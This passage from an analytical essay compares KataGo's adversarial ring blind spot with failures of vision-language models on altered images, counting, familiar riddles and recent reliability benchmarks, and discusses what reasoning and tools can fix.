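Tong and colleagues chose these pairs because CLIP confused the two images in each, so they aren't a representative sample of photographs. But the researchers didn't alter the pictures, and an attacker could find similar ones in the same way.

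Newer systems are much better. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the results of five series of models and estimated how much error would remain with unlimited model size and image detail. For perception tasks, the estimate was close to zero in 72% of the fits but at least 20% in another fifth. These are extrapolations, and a new kind of encoder could do better.

Counting is still especially difficult. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), the models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, answered between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and all of them got the same 61.8% wrong. Because the models have different designs, one faulty encoder is unlikely to be the cause.

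### Falsehoods and familiar riddles

Breadth can also create errors, because a model learns what people write whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, and 30% say it doesn't. If the model gives the false claim probability *p*, its average penalty is:

−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This is smallest when *p* is 0.7. Ten times as much text with the same mixture would give the same result, so the model would repeat the falsehood most of the time even with perfect training.

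A real model can do better than this by using context. It may learn that medical journals reject the claim and that chain emails repeat it, and later training can teach it to answer like the journals. But that training has to reward true answers, which pretraining alone does not do.

*Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) gave people and models the same questions and found that their wrong answers were often the same or very similar. This is weak evidence that the models copied human mistakes, since something in the question might have misled both. Either way, a mistake that competent people share isn't a blind spot. KataGo can't pick up human misconceptions about Go because its self-play training starts without human games.

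Familiar riddles are a better candidate for errors caused by habits learned from human data. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. If the doors are glass and the contestant has already picked the car, the contestant can see it and should stay, but a model that answers from memory would recommend switching.

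Altered versions of the problem, like those of any famous riddle, are too rare in the training data to discourage a model from reciting the usual answer. Broad pretraining does harm here, because a model that had never read about the problem would have no answer to recite.

*BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions with traps of this general kind. Every model failed three of the questions on every attempt and solved ten others every time. Easy and impossible questions sometimes came from the same category, so the exact wording of the trap mattered. The researchers thought people would find the questions trivial, but they did not test any people.

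That omission matters because people fall for such traps too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar mistakes when a one-word change to an everyday problem changed the right answer. People tended to make the same mistakes when they saw the problems again, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. Some altered riddles probably do expose blind spots, but a researcher has to show that people get them right.

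### Birds with three legs

The clearest case of an expectation overriding the evidence comes from pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of something familiar and asked models to count what was there. For instance, they used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People checked the pictures and discarded any unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

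Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. Their average scores were very different once the pictures changed:

| Subject | Example of a change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row too many | 2.26% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star missing | 9.25% |
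| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing at the start | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | Lines that really do differ in length | 50.87% |

The average across the seven subjects was 17.05%. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because it includes unaltered illusions and random guessing would score 50%.

About 76% of the models' answers were the number expected for the normal version of the subject, so poor counting alone does not explain the errors. When Vo and colleagues asked direct questions, such as whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs", the models were right only 25% of the time. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

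A strong expectation can help a model interpret an unclear picture. Suppose only one bird picture in 10,000 shows a third leg, and what the model sees is 100 times as likely if the bird has three legs as if it has two. The odds of three legs are then 100 to 9,999, a chance of about 1%. Two is therefore the sensible answer for a blurry photo, where the third leg may be a twig. The model makes a mistake when it relies on the expectation just as heavily for a clear picture.

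Some of these failures reflect worse on the models than others. A fifth leg on a puma is easy to see, but telling a Go board with 20 lines from one with 19 requires careful counting, and the models scored 0% on Go boards. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, which is far better than the models but shows that some of the questions are not trivial.

The patterned grids also show that a model's expectations need not come from pretraining. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so no model could have learned them in pretraining, yet more than half of the wrong counts matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

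### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models have since outperformed most of those used in these tests. The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 simple questions. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in an image have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

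Kelly and colleagues scored the models on questions that come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants.

Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score therefore mostly reflects how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, rather than new failures.

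These scores also depend on how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, the strongest of which were from spring 2026, had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The error rate of 2% to 4% on these questions is therefore probably much higher than the rate on easy questions in general. But the method is well suited to finding blind spots because it searches for failures.

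Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% involved position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounted objects. A question with a picture produced roughly twice as many errors as one without, so the number of picture questions (316 of 544) only partly explains why pictures caused most of the errors.

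A blind spot is by definition a consistent failure, so most of these failures don't qualify in the best models. A model that miscounts the mugs once in 30 attempts is unreliable, but KataGo repeatedly loses its rings to the adversary.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of more consistent failure. One picture shows a long shelf of law books with a few gaps, and the question is whether two more would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. However, Elorian chose these examples to make a point, and some of its answers are debatable. For example, when asked where a traveller entered a painting, it marks "the lower-left side" wrong because its expected answer is the bottom edge.

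### What reasoning and tools can fix

A defender of broad pretraining can reply that many of these faults are temporary. Reasoning models can spell words and recall most reversed facts, and newer encoders capture details that CLIP missed. A model with tools can crop a picture, enlarge it and count the legs with a program.

This is a good argument against the claim that language models will always fail at these tasks, but a weaker defence of the prediction about pretraining. If a model needs a thousand extra tokens to avoid an error, the error was still there after pretraining. Search similarly corrects some of the mistakes made by KataGo's network, but KataGo still loses to the cyclic attack at 10 million visits.

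Reasoning and tools also help less with pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning brought much smaller gains on pictures than on text. On Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Giving o4-mini tools raised its score only from 23.18% to 25.08%, mainly because it used them on fewer than a third of the questions. When it did use them, accuracy rose with the time it spent, so the tools might have helped more if it had used them more often.

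Models now use such tools much more readily, but inspecting an image at length doesn't ensure that they will interpret it correctly. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools for questions about scientific pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same, 60% against 59%. The best score was 64%. These pictures require expertise, so the failures aren't blind spots.

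### Which failures resemble the rings?

The altered pictures are the closest match to KataGo's blind spot, because in both cases the system has the information it needs but applies a simple rule that nearly always works. KataGo seems to add up liberties as if no group ever formed a ring. The models seem to recognise the animal and answer with the number of legs it usually has. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the image encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had kept that information, whereas CLIP loses the direction a dog is facing.

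The models were overconfident, as KataGo was about ring-shaped groups of stones. For example, o3 answered 36.1% of the questions about altered pictures without any reasoning.

Wu tested the explanation for rings by breaking the loop, and Vo and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the background from their pictures. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. This supports the idea that recognising a familiar scene triggers the error, though less decisively than Wu's test, where the error disappeared.

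Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. Showing the models examples of five-legged pumas in the prompt did not help. Models trained specifically to count did better, but answered only 36.02% of the questions correctly. Within two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse, and gave the expected answer, such as four legs for a puma, about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. If more knowledge protected against blind spots, the larger versions should have done better.

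The two blind spots differ in where the rule comes from. KataGo's rule probably survives because large rings are rare in its games. A language model's training data includes plenty of birds, and its rule is strong because nearly all of them have two legs. A broader collection of ordinary pictures and text would strengthen that rule unless it also included many more three-legged birds.

It is unclear how far the similarity goes, because nobody seems to have attacked a repaired model the way Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's seeded networks. One could train a model on images of five-legged mammals until it counted the legs correctly, then let an adversary search for other changes, such as a missing leg, a second tail or a clock with 13 hours. If the model handled these too, it would have learned to count what the image shows. If it gave the usual number for each new change, it would be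 in much the same position as KataGo after each new set of rings.
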